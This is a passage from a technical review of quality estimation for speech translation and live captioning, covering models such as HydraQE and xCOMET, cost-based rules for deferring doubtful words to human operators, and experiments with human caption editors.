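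The same thing will tend to happen whenever a service checks a translation against the transcript it was made from, rather than against a transcript from a second speech recogniser.

Across many sentences, the advantage of direct models is less clear. Han and colleagues compared model scores with human ratings of English talks translated into German. The best direct model reached a correlation of 0.509 and the best cascade 0.503, while a text model given a human transcript reached 0.580. Züfle and colleagues found that COMETKiwi's average tau fell from 34.6% with human transcripts to 28.6% with transcripts from a speech recogniser that had a word error rate of 24.4%. An earlier direct model scored close to that, at 29.8%. They also trained one large speech-language model to judge translations from different inputs. It scored 40.1% from audio alone, 43.3% from a recogniser's transcript alone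 and about 45% from both. A service that already has a transcript would probably get the best results by supplying it along with the audio.

A model with access to the audio may not use it. When Züfle and colleagues replaced each recording with an unrelated one, two of their own audio-only models lost only 2.4 and 3.1 points of tau, which suggests that they were mostly rating how the translation read. No model they tested reliably identified which translation fitted the speaker's gender, pauses or emphasis. In some models, the speaker's gender could be recovered from the internal states but did not affect the score. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples where gender mattered.

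### HydraQE

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) entered a direct model in the IWSLT competition and describe it in *HydraQE*. They started from a speech recogniser with 1.7 billion parameters and fed it the audio followed by the translation. They added a small network that lets every part of the audio and translation influence every other part, then reduces the result to one list of numbers. Three output networks, or heads, each turn that list into a score.

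Each head learned from a different set of scores. One used human ratings of about 28,500 translations. The other two learned to imitate the scores that the text models MetricX-24 and xCOMET had given machine translations when they had access to the correct translation. Because badly wrong translations were scarce, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier also made some by cutting off the ends of sentences, swapping in random words or substituting unrelated sentences. Training began with these artificial examples and gradually added human ratings. The submitted score was a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the human-ratings head's output and one quarter on the MetricX head's.

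| Test results | Input | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| HydraQE | Audio | 29.1% |
| CometKiwi | Human transcript | 28.5% |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 22.7% |
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 19.4% |

The comparison favoured CometKiwi because it used a human transcript, which no live service has while a speech is in progress. HydraQE still did better, but only slightly. Both models ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the human judges, and HydraQE got about three more pairs right in every thousand. The test covered only translation from English into German and Chinese.

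HydraQE's two imitating heads scored bad translations too generously, and the artificial examples did not fix this. A service that sent only low-scoring sentences to an operator could therefore miss some of the worst translations.

### Marking the wrong words

Macháček and colleagues tested whether software could mark the specific passages that were mistranslated. Three volunteers labelled errors in 32 minutes of material, which included a Czech debate translated into English and an English talk translated into Czech, German and Hebrew. They marked critical errors, which changed the meaning beyond what a listener could repair, as well as minor errors, negligible errors and redundant words. The researchers then ran xCOMET and a speech-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on the same translations. Here precision is the share of marked characters that were in a real error, and recall is the share of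 characters in real errors that the model marked.

| Model and input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, human transcript | 18.8% | 57.2% |
| xCOMET, recogniser's transcript | 17.3% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and recogniser's transcript | 16.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio only | 14.8% | 48.6% |

The 57% recall depends on a human transcript, so the second row is more relevant to a live service. At those rates, xCOMET would flag about 410 of every 1,000 mistranslated characters, along with nearly 2,000 correct ones, so an operator would spend most of the time reading correct text. The flags might be somewhat more useful than these figures suggest, because a flag that covers a whole clause around one wrong word has low precision but still leads the operator to the error.

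Scores for individual languages also differed widely from the averages. xCOMET's F1 score was 38.7% from English into Czech but 1.8% into Hebrew, where it marked almost nothing. People are not perfectly consistent at this task either. When the Czech and German volunteers repeated their labelling a month later, the F1 between their two attempts was 72% for Czech and 56% for German.

An operator might prefer to see only critical errors, but both models were worse at judging severity than at finding errors. The number of errors also makes review difficult. In the 14-minute Czech debate, a simultaneous translation system made 149 errors, 42 of them critical, an average of one critical error every 20 seconds. A cascade that worked from the finished recording made 70 errors, eight of them critical. The two systems used different models, so having to translate before the speaker had finished may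 explain only part of the gap.

### Judging before the sentence is complete

In tests, a quality estimation model usually receives a complete sentence and its translation. During a live event, a program has to split the speech into segments, and it can split it in the wrong place. Züfle and colleagues found a clip containing only the word "Right." paired with German for "approaches symmetric, right?" The extra words probably belonged to the previous clip, but a model comparing this pair might mark them as invented.

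Context can also arrive late, as when a German speaker says "Ich habe das Medikament gestern Abend nicht genommen" ("I did not take the medicine last night"), where "nicht" comes just before the final verb. A careful translation system waits for such words. *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) instructs a model to output only what "has become certain from the audio so far", and otherwise nothing. A quality estimation model that compared the speech so far with the translation so far would treat this sensible delay as an omission. If the quality estimation model waited for the end of the sentence, listeners might already have heard a wrong translation.

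Extra context does not always improve error detection. When Macháček and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni the sentences before and after the one it was checking, along with the audio and transcript, its F1 fell from 23.9% to 17.0%.

Estimating translation quality takes time. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (Farooq and Kanojia, 2026) describes a translator built on a small computer with 4 GB of memory. The translator compares numerical representations of the source and translation, and tries again if their similarity falls below a cut-off. One utterance of about ten seconds took 41 seconds to process, including 13 for the correction. Faster hardware would shorten this considerably, but any check adds some delay unless the service releases the translation before checking it.

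The results also show that a small change in the cut-off can have a large effect. At 0.80 the system never tried again, while at 0.90 it retried more than half of 1,012 sentences. Using the similarity score to choose among the new candidates brought no significant improvement. Choosing the candidate most like the others brought a significant improvement, but of only 0.67 BLEU points.

None of these studies measured the accuracy of quality estimates during a live event.

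| Study | Material for the quality test | Live element |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Recorded sentences and talks | None |
| Züfle and colleagues | Recorded talks and test sentences | None |
| Krahn and Fosler-Lussier | Competition recordings | None |
| Macháček and colleagues | Recorded debate and talk | One translation system worked simultaneously; labelling came later |
| Xue and colleagues | Recorded talks | Translation ran simultaneously; scoring came later |
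| Farooq and Kanojia | Written sentences | Demonstration of live translation |

Macháček and colleagues used sentence boundaries prepared in advance, which IWSLT calls unrealistic. Post and Hoang, in *Effects of automatic alignment on speech translation metrics*, likewise point out that deployed services cannot avoid automatic segmentation. Precision and recall in live use could therefore be lower than the figures above. Han and colleagues left scoring unfinished speech to future work.

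### Translating back

Another way to check a translation is to translate it back into the original language and compare the result with the source. A person who speaks only one of the two languages can do this. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) had physicians decide whether to show patients translated discharge instructions. Quality estimates helped the physicians judge when to rely on a translation, but back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors.

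Back-translation can also hide errors. If a system translates "tit for tat" word for word, the result may be meaningless in the other language but still translate back to "tit for tat". *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites this example in a review of earlier work, and describes a study in which back-translation raised 52 users' confidence but not the quality of their translations. *AskQE* (2025) estimated how often errors disappear by planting them in written translations and having GPT-4 look for them after back-translation. GPT-4 could still identify about 87% to 90% of them, so at least one in ten disappeared.

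Software can make the comparison too. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 passages of written Pali, an ancient Indian language, chosen to include more errors than usual. Reviewing the 20% that changed most in back-translation would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the reviewed passages would have contained a major error. A simpler score that needed no back-translation caught 71.0%, and combining the two raised the share only to 72.5%.

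In live interpreting, back-translation requires a second translation and a person or program to compare it with the source. An automatic comparison with the transcript would also miss the recognition error that turned a championship into a camp, because "camp" would translate back to "campamento", the word already in the transcript. The speaker could catch that error if the service showed the back-translation and the speaker had time to read it.

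### Asking the speaker

A system can also ask the speaker to repeat a doubtful passage. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, trained a detector to find errors that would disappear if the same words reached the recogniser more clearly. Their system quotes the words on either side of the passage and asks the speaker for what came between them. A language model then uses the reply to rewrite only that passage.

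On meetings recorded with distant microphones, repetition removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the replies. It removed 16% when the replies came from recordings made close to the speaker, probably because those included hesitations and other people's voices, which the recogniser misheard. This required a burden score of about six a minute, counting each interruption as one and each repeated word as 0.05. Five interruptions and 20 repeated words a minute, for example, would score six. Few speakers would tolerate a question every 12 seconds, and Parashar and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real replies.

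One question may not be enough. In a favourable example from Peng and colleagues, a series of questions reduced WER from 41.0% to 2.4%, but the first answer reduced it only to 34.2%. Their system asks for a repetition in a quieter place if poor sound is the suspected cause, or for a spelling if the term may be unfamiliar.

Repeating a word can correct a recognition error, but if the system recognized "discharge" correctly and chose the wrong meaning, the nurse could repeat it ten times and get the same translation. The system would have to detect that the translation was doubtful, then ask which meaning she intended. Asking "Did you say 'discharge'?" would make matters worse, because she would truthfully answer yes and the wrong translation would stand. Both kinds of question suit conversations in which people take turns. In a lecture, an operator who knows both languages could check the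 passage without stopping the speaker.

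## The rule that decides what goes to a person

The simplest routing rule sends every word that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, to an operator. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, how likely the operator is to fix it, and how much time and effort checking takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that c is the real chance that a word is right. Let L be the harm an error would do, r the chance that an operator fixes a wrong word in time, and k the cost of checking. If the service releases the word unchecked, the expected harm is:

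(1 − c)L

If it sends the word to an operator, it pays for the check and still suffers the harm when the word is wrong and the operator fails to fix it:

k + (1 − c)(1 − r)L

Sending the word is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(1 − c)Lr > k, or c < 1 − k ÷ (Lr)

All errors and checks must be measured in the same unit. In the invented figures below, one wrong ordinary word counts as 1 and one check counts as 0.1, so the service would accept up to ten checks to prevent one such error.

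| Word | L | r | Send if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 1 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Ordinary word, poor sound | 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Dose of a medicine | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9875 |
| Repeated "the" | 0.1 | 0.8 | never |

A repeated "the" is not worth checking even if it is certainly wrong. Poor sound lowers the confidence threshold below which a word goes to the operator, because the operator is less likely to hear the word correctly.

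The formula assumes that operators never spoil a correct word. If they spoil one with probability d, the left side becomes (1 − c)Lr − cLd. If d is 0.02, the threshold for an ordinary word falls from 0.875 to about 0.854.

A service can't apply these thresholds directly to a recogniser's raw scores. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine recognisers and found that the cut-off with the best balance of precision and recall averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google. Whisper's averaged 0.70 but varied widely between transcripts. A service must therefore find which raw score corresponds to a 0.875 chance of being right. The conversion from scores to probabilities needs to be accurate only near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

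### From rejecting to deferring

The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, if the penalty for an error is 1, the system declines when the probability that its best answer is correct is at most 1 minus the penalty for declining. The formula above gives the same threshold if L and r are both 1, which means whoever receives the rejected item always gets it right in time.

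Sometimes a service knows how much output it can check but not what each check costs. It can then use selective prediction, which fixes the share of items to accept without a check (coverage) and minimizes the error rate among them (risk). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best rule is again a threshold on expected harm, set to give the required coverage.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the items from most to least confident, accepts a growing share of them, and plots the error rate among the accepted items at each step. The error rate starts low and rises as more doubtful items are accepted if the confidence scores are informative, but stays roughly flat if they are useless. The area under the curve summarises the result, and a smaller area is better.

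*PolyRoute* (2026), a test of models that sort requests in twelve languages, shows how much the curves can differ. One model was wrong on 22.7% of all items and on 16.7% of its most confident 80%. The corresponding figures for a model with further training were 6.2% and 1.2%. The least confident fifth therefore contained about 41% of the first model's errors and 85% of the second's, although the second made only 20 errors. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which tested language models on tasks such as programming, the least confident fifth contained half of all errors.

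The curve describes only the accepted items. In captioning, a flagged word can still reach the audience, and its accuracy then depends on the operator. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which takes the person's accuracy into account. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a rare form of skin cancer, but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should make the decision however uncertain it is. They proved that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person does equally well on every item.

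*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The paper also recommends training the model and the deferral rule together, so that training can focus on items the expert would get wrong. A captioning service that buys its recogniser can't train the two together, but it can estimate r separately for different kinds of problem.

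The rule can reverse the order that confidence alone would give. Suppose a mumbled word has a confidence score of 0.3 and the operator has one chance in ten of making it out. The expected benefit of a check is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, below the 0.1 needed to justify one, so the word does not go to the operator. A surname scores 0.7, but the operator has a list of speakers and would fix an error nine times in ten. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the surname goes to the operator.

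The service could also show a blank in place of the mumbled word. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people whether a transcript with wrong words or one with blanks was more reliable. From 980 answers, they estimated that a blank is about half as bad as a wrong word. Their measure also gives credit for each correct word, so a blank is better only when the word has less than about a 25% chance of being right.

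Blanking words that scored below a threshold barely helped in their tests. On audiobooks, it raised the reliability score, which has a maximum of 1, from 0.860 to 0.865, while a recogniser trained to leave blanks reached 0.881. On speech that mixed English and Mandarin, it raised the score from −0.11 to −0.07, while the trained recogniser reached 0.48. Much of the trained recogniser's gain on mixed speech came from better recognition, because the training also raised the share of words it got right from 59% to 74%.

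### How much harm an error does

The harm weight L lets a rule treat a wrong dose as more serious than a wrong "the". In the simulated consultations that Jiang and colleagues transcribed, "two hours" of intense pain became "two days", and "flights of stairs" became "steps", which made a patient who tired after three or four flights seem severely limited. Even with clean recordings, 19% of their transcripts had at least one clinical detail reversed, such as a denied symptom recorded as a reported one.

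Most errors do much less damage. Clinicians who rated faulty transcripts for Ellis and colleagues found that most had no effect on their understanding of the patient, although the average word error rate was 51%. A service could have experts grade its own errors the same way, then set a weight for each type of word. The weights would need to vary by event, since a wrong number matters more in a pharmacy lecture than in an anecdote.

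The software must also recognise which words should carry a high weight. Numbers and negations are easy to list, and an organiser can supply names. For medical terms, the software could use the fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury that Behling (2026) compiled in *MedWER* to measure errors. A list fails when the recogniser has replaced a drug name with ordinary words or left out "not". Giving extra weight to the whole passage after a phrase such as "allergic to" would catch some of these cases, but would also produce more flags.

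A high weight also pushes the threshold into the range where recognisers tend to be overconfident. The threshold of 0.9875 in the table requires a confidence score that can distinguish a 98% chance of being correct from a 99% chance, and few scores can do that. It may be simpler to check every dose.

### When operators cannot check everything

If there are more flags than an operator can handle, each check takes time from another. The service should then rank flags by the harm a check is likely to prevent per second, where t is the time it takes:

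(1 − c)Lr ÷ t

In this invented example, the third row adds up the expected errors in a ten-word clause.

| Flag | Expected harm, (1 − c)L | r | Seconds | Harm prevented per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, c = 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary word, c = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Garbled clause, average c = 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Mumbled word, c = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.02 |

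The dose comes first although it has the highest confidence, and the mumbled word comes last although it has the lowest.

Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *Transcribing Against Time*, built a system that divides a transcript of recorded speech into segments and chooses which ones a person should check, so as to fix the most errors within a set time. They argue that a time budget is easier to choose than a confidence threshold. They initially estimated that a segment of n words takes 2 + n seconds, so a single word takes 3 seconds and a ten-word segment takes 12. An earlier paper, Sperber and Neubig's *Segmentation for Efficient Supervised Language Annotation with an Explicit Cost-Utility Tradeoff*, explains that short segments waste less time on correct words, while long ones require less switching between passages.

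The system then learned each person's speed as they worked. In a study with 12 people, this improved efficiency by 15% on average, and by 42% for those who differed most from the first estimate. Live captioning would gain less from such planning, because the software can't compare a doubtful word with words that haven't been spoken yet.

A live rule must therefore decide on each flag as it arrives. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) does this by putting a "shadow price" on each worker's time. The system subtracts this value from the worker's expected accuracy and gives the task to whoever has the highest result. If a person is better than the machine at everything but can take only 10% of the tasks, the best policy sends them the 10% where their advantage is greatest.

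The system keeps a running total for each worker and uses it to set a penalty for sending that worker a task. The higher the total, the higher the penalty. In this example, the person's total rises by 0.9 for every task they receive and falls by 0.1 for every task that goes elsewhere, but never below zero. This keeps the person's long-run share of tasks close to 10%, though it does not prevent a rush of flags in a difficult minute.

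In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) make the penalty for a check, k, depend on the queue. Each new item makes later ones wait, so k grows as the queue fills, and the threshold falls. They tested the rule in simulations with language models' answers to mathematics and medical questions. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each item waiting in the queue. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing an item in each round. With these settings, the best rule never sends the expert an answer that is more than 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty.

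In the simulations, the uncalibrated confidence score was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. Treating that share as the chance of being right did little harm on most of the mathematics tests. On the medical questions, where agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy, the extra loss compared with the best possible rule was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

A system that learns its true accuracy during live use can check an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few answers with a certain score happen to be right, the system can wrongly treat that score as safe and stop sending such answers for review, so the mistake is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst accuracy that is consistent with the reviews so far. A captioning service could also send operators a small random sample of high-scoring words. The simulations assumed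 that the expert is always right, but live operators make mistakes.

A much blunter rule, based on capacity, has official approval in the United States. According to the FCC's *CaptionCall Certified Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), a captioned telephone service planned to use software captions in overflow periods, when no communications assistant was available. That rule does not depend on how well the software performs on a particular call.

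### Old flags and repeated switching

A flag loses value while it waits, because a reader may already have acted on the wrong word or stopped following. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) addresses a similar problem with social media posts, which do harm only while people are still viewing them. Its rule sends a post to a reviewer if the harm the post could do over its remaining life outweighs the delay that sending it would cause. The rule estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did much better than rules that ignored the queue. Fixed thresholds send too much to reviewers when they are busy and too little when they are free.

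For captions, the time limit follows from the first formula if r falls as the flag ages. Suppose r starts at 0.8 and halves every five seconds. An ordinary word with a confidence of 0.5 is worth checking while r is above 0.2, so the software should drop the flag after ten seconds. A dose with a confidence of 0.9 and a weight of 10 stays worth checking for 15 seconds. The real rate of decline would depend on how long the text stays on screen and whether the service delays it. *Real-time transcription correction system*, a patent by Colwell, Engelke and colleagues (2003), describes a method that holds words in a buffer so an assistant can correct them before the reader receives them. The delay then sets the time limit, and under the patent it can vary with the error rate or the user's preference.

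A rule that hands over a whole session needs a different safeguard. Suppose a person takes over whenever the estimated error rate exceeds 12%, and successive half-minute estimates are 9%, 13%, 11%, 13%, 10%, 7% and 5%. With a single threshold, the session would switch four times. If the person instead stayed until the estimate fell below 6%, the session would switch only twice. Engineers call this gap between the on and off thresholds hysteresis.

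The gap has to be wider than the random variation in the estimate. Half a minute of speech at 150 words a minute contains 75 words. If the true error rate is 6%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by nearly three percentage points either way, even if the software could count every error. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but delays detection of a real problem.

### A lecture in numbers

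In a hypothetical lecture at 150 words a minute, the recogniser gets 6% of the words wrong, or nine a minute. The flags catch 70% of these errors (recall), and 30% of the flagged words are wrong (precision).

- Real errors flagged: 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 a minute
- All flags: 6.3 ÷ 0.3 = 21 a minute
- Errors fixed, if the operator corrects 80% of those flagged: 6.3 × 0.8 = 5.0 a minute
- Residual errors: 9 − 5.0 = 4.0 a minute, or 2.6% of words

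Of the 4.0 that remain, 2.7 never received a flag. Even a perfect operator who checked only the flags would leave those.

Raising the confidence threshold flags more words, which increases recall but lowers precision. The other two rows of this table use invented but plausible values.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Flags a minute | Errors fixed | Residual errors | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
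| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.1% |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.6% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.15 | 54 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.7% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one adds about 14 flags a minute and fixes 2.2 more errors. If each check is weighted at 0.1 and each error at 1, the extra checks add 1.4 units of burden and prevent 2.2 units of harm. Moving to the high threshold isn't worthwhile, because it adds another 33 flags, or 3.3 units, and fixes only 1.4 more errors. That estimate also depends on one person handling nearly a flag a second while still fixing 80% of the errors.

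Even 21 flags a minute may be too many. If the operator can handle 12 a minute and picks them at random, 6.1 errors remain, the same as with the low threshold, which produces seven flags. If the software puts the lowest-scoring words first, about 5.4 remain. Weighting words by the harm an error could cause would change the order again. If six of the 150 words each minute are numbers, names or negations, checking all of them adds at most six flags.

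The recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested had higher precision and lower recall than in this lecture. With Rev AI's figures (precision 0.49, recall 0.64), the lecture would produce about 12 flags a minute and leave 4.4 errors. With AssemblyAI's (0.46 and 0.36), it would produce seven flags and leave 6.4 errors. Kuhn and colleagues also counted how many words different thresholds marked in three German Whisper transcripts with error rates close to 6%. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88 marked about 4% of words, or six a minute at the lecture's pace. A threshold of 0.99 marked 13% to 21%, or 20 to 32 a minute.

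All these calculations leave out deletions, which can't be flagged because they have no confidence score. If a fifth of all errors were deletions, as in Kuhn and colleagues' English recordings, the lecture would have about two missing words a minute in addition to the nine wrong ones. With the middle threshold, about six errors a minute would then remain, and changing the threshold would not catch the missing words.

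## How editors correct captions during an event

To correct a caption, an editor has to notice the wrong word, work out what the speaker said, go to the error, type the replacement and find the current line again. If the speaker is talking at 150 words a minute, a four-second correction leaves the editor ten words behind. Early designs for live editing were meant to shorten one of these steps or divide the work among several people. Newer designs use software to make some of the corrections or to stop mistakes from recurring.

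### Choosing from a list

*A system for real time collaborative transcription correction* (Bell, Fainberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an editing tool for news captions that highlights low-confidence words and suggests replacements. The suggestions come from a confusion network, which lists the candidate words the recogniser scored at each point in the sentence. If the caption reads "new breakfast talks", the editor can click "breakfast" and choose "brexit" or "breaks", type something else, or delete the word.

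Each edit also goes to a server, which first updates the rest of the sentence. The recogniser stores its alternative word sequences in a network called a lattice. The server discards the sequences that conflict with the edit and selects the best-scoring one that remains. Suppose the caption reads "the meet her reading" and the editor changes "meet" to "meter". "Meter" covers the sound of both "meet" and "her", so the best remaining sequence may drop "her" without a second edit.

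If the editor typed a word that was not in the recogniser's vocabulary, the server also searches recent recordings for other places where someone may have said it. Find-and-replace would not work, because the recogniser may have written an unknown "Brexit" as "breaks it" in one sentence and "Brecht's it" in another. Finally, the server uses the corrections and the past week's news to adjust the recogniser's language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another.

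Suggestions can include only words the recogniser knows, so the editor still has to type new names, which are often the most important words in a news story. Bell and colleagues report no test with editors, so it is unknown how much time the suggestions save or how often an automatic update spoils a correct word.

### Typing a word and letting software place it

Gaur, Metze and colleagues (2015), in *Using Keyword Spotting to Help Humans Correct Captioning Faster*, let editors correct an error without moving to it in the caption. If the recogniser writes "some of four" for "semaphore", the editor types "semaphore" and presses return. A program searches the lattice for moments in the last few seconds when the speaker could have said that word. It picks the most likely moment where the caption doesn't already contain the word, and replaces the text there with it.

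A ten-second search worked best in practice and captured 93% of the valid corrections. A shorter search misses corrections from slow typists, and a longer one finds more false matches.

Eleven online workers each corrected the captions for one TED talk of about 15 minutes. The researchers also simulated an ideal editor who supplied every missing or substituted word within a second.

| Errors per 100 words spoken | Recogniser alone | One worker | Ideal editor |
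|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 12.8 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Deletions | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Insertions | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| All errors (WER) | 19.2 | 16.6 | 9.6 |

Even the ideal editor left half of the errors uncorrected. The method replaces words already in the caption, so it can't reliably restore a missing one. For example, if an editor typed "not" to repair "you should take these tablets", the new word might overwrite "should" or "take".

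The real workers entered a word every 6.7 seconds on average, but correcting every error would have required one every 2.2 seconds. Of the words they entered, 3.9% had spelling mistakes and 21.4% were words the recogniser had already got right. The remaining entries amounted to 29.5% of the possible corrections. Most workers said it was hard to read, listen and type at the same time, and some had trouble catching up after each entry. The tool made corrections easier to enter, but the workers still had to compare the text with the speech.

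### Dividing the work

Broadcasters have long combined editors with other captioning methods. In *Experiment of Real-Time Captioning for Broadcast News Using Speech Recognition*, Homma, Onoe and colleagues (2007) used speech recognition directly on some of the programme's sound and had a respeaker repeat the rest. They concluded that the respeaker and one or two people correcting errors could caption a typical news programme.

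The groups of typists in *Scribe* typed captions from scratch. Each person heard the audio at normal volume for four seconds in every ten, and more quietly the rest of the time. The louder stretches came at different times for different people, which encouraged them to type different parts. Software lined up the overlapping fragments and merged them into one caption.

On average, one typist captured 29% of the words within ten seconds. Ten typists together captured 93.2%, but the merged caption contained only 74%, so merging lost about a fifth of the words they had typed. A professional CART captioner captured 88.5%. A later version played each typist's part at half speed and sped up the rest. With this version, online workers captured 11% more words. Student volunteers, who already captured about 70%, typed each word sooner but captured no more words.

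In *Evaluation of Real-time Captioning by Machine Recognition with Human Support*, Takagi, Itoh and Shinkawa (2015) of IBM in Tokyo divided up the work of correcting a speech recogniser's Japanese output. People speak Japanese at 400 to 600 characters a minute but typically type it at 100 to 200. The software cut each meeting into segments and distributed them among three to eight people without captioning training, who listened and corrected the text. Over four meetings, the recogniser's error rate ranged from 29.3% to 42.8%, and captions appeared 23 to 59 seconds late on average, mostly because of the time spent correcting them.

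Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants valued having the full wording because their usual written summaries captured only about a fifth of a conversation. But they found it hard to follow text that kept changing on several lines at once. Several editors working in parallel can cause this problem even if every change is an improvement.

In meetings, an editor may also need to correct speaker labels. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) studies a system that lets users do this during the meeting. WER does not normally count speaker errors, but attributing a promise or an objection to the wrong person can mislead a reader more than a wrong word.

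### Three editors and one transcript

The most detailed evidence on untrained editors comes from the German experiment by Kuhn and colleagues. Its 75 participants were mostly computer science students, and all were native German speakers without a hearing disability. Sixty edited captions for a ten-minute science animation in groups of three, and the other 15 only watched it. The animation's professional narrator spoke at 135 words a minute.

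The editors shared a text document in which the transcript appeared word by word, in time with the sound. Each person's changes appeared in a different colour. The editors could not talk to one another or pause the video. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work, with five groups for each.

| Arrangement | What the three editors did | WER after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All corrected whatever they noticed | 6.2% |
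| Delayed | They heard the audio 0, 10 and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
| Chunked | They took turns correcting successive passages | 6.3% |
| Mixed | Two took turns, and the third proofread with audio 10 seconds late | 5.8% |

Every group improved on the original 9.3%. The differences between the four arrangements were not statistically significant, but with only five groups per arrangement and group results ranging from 5.2% to 7.4%, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the mixed arrangement. The editors preferred taking turns because they got in each other's way less and had more time to review their own passage.

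Groups removed a net total of about four errors a minute, or 1.4 per person. The single workers in the keyword experiment each removed nearly four a minute, from text with twice the error rate. The material and tools differed too much for a strict comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that errors take longer to find when there are fewer. In Germany, two editors may also have spent time on the same error.

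Editing was also tiring. On a standard questionnaire that scores the demands of a task from 0 to 100, editors averaged 44.4 and people who only watched averaged 13.4. Thirty-one editors called the work stressful or demanding, while 13 found it easy or relaxing. In a quiz on the video, editors answered an average of 4 questions correctly and viewers answered 5.5. Thirty-three editors said they had been unable to follow the content at all. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that editors should not be members of the audience. A student who corrects captions for a deaf classmate, for example, may miss much of the lecture.

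The researchers told editors to ignore punctuation and capital letters, but punctuation errors still fell by 23% and capitalisation errors by 15%. Word error rate (WER) does not reflect this improvement.

To find out how accurate captions need to be, the researchers showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people a video whose captions had a different error rate in each quarter. The participants rated captions with 2.2% and 4.9% of words wrong as significantly easier to understand than captions with 9.5% or 14.7% wrong. The edited transcripts averaged 6.2%, which is closer to 4.9% than to 9.5%, but the participants never saw the edited captions.

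Lowering WER may not improve readers' opinions by a similar amount. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) had 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rate live television clips. WER and two measures that weight errors by severity matched those ratings fairly well for the broadcasters' own captions, but much less well for ASR captions. Judging edited ASR captions by WER alone is therefore risky. Some readers also care who produced the text. Participants in Kuhn and colleagues' discussions valued human effort and found human mistakes easier to forgive.

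The experiment made editing easier because the recording was clean and the narrator spoke clearly. The words also came from a finished transcript, so they appeared without the delays and revisions of a live recogniser. But nothing marked the doubtful words, so the editors had to search the whole text, which made the task harder than it needed to be.

The choice of recogniser made more difference than the editors did. Kuhn and colleagues ran ten recognisers on the video and chose a transcript of about average accuracy for the editors to correct. Without any editing, Speechmatics had a WER of 3.7% and Whisper 4.1%, both lower than the best group of editors achieved. These recognisers may do worse live than on a recording, but a service with a mediocre recogniser should probably replace it before hiring three people to correct its output. The experiment does not show how much editors would improve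 the best transcript, which had about one error every 12 seconds.

### When it is faster to start again

Correcting a very bad transcript can take longer than typing a new one. Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) put the threshold at a word error rate of about 30% in *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*. Designers of captioning systems, including *Scribe*, have since cited this figure as a limit.

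In the first of the two studies behind it, which Gaur (2015) published earlier under the same title, 160 online workers transcribed one-minute clips from TED talks. One group typed everything from scratch, and nine other groups corrected transcripts with word error rates (WER) between 15% and 55%. All had to submit text with a WER below 10%. Correcting was faster than typing when the original WER was below about 30%, and slower when it was higher.

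Correction times rose until the word error rate (WER) reached about 45%, then fell because more workers deleted the text and started again. When over half the words were wrong, 42.5% of workers did this, compared with 7.1% when WER was under 30%. Many workers with transcripts between 30% and 45% were therefore still repairing text that they could have retyped faster. In the second study, 16 people each worked with transcripts of varying quality, and they were less willing to abandon a bad transcript after seeing good ones. Live editors might make the same mistake when a recogniser starts to fail after working well.

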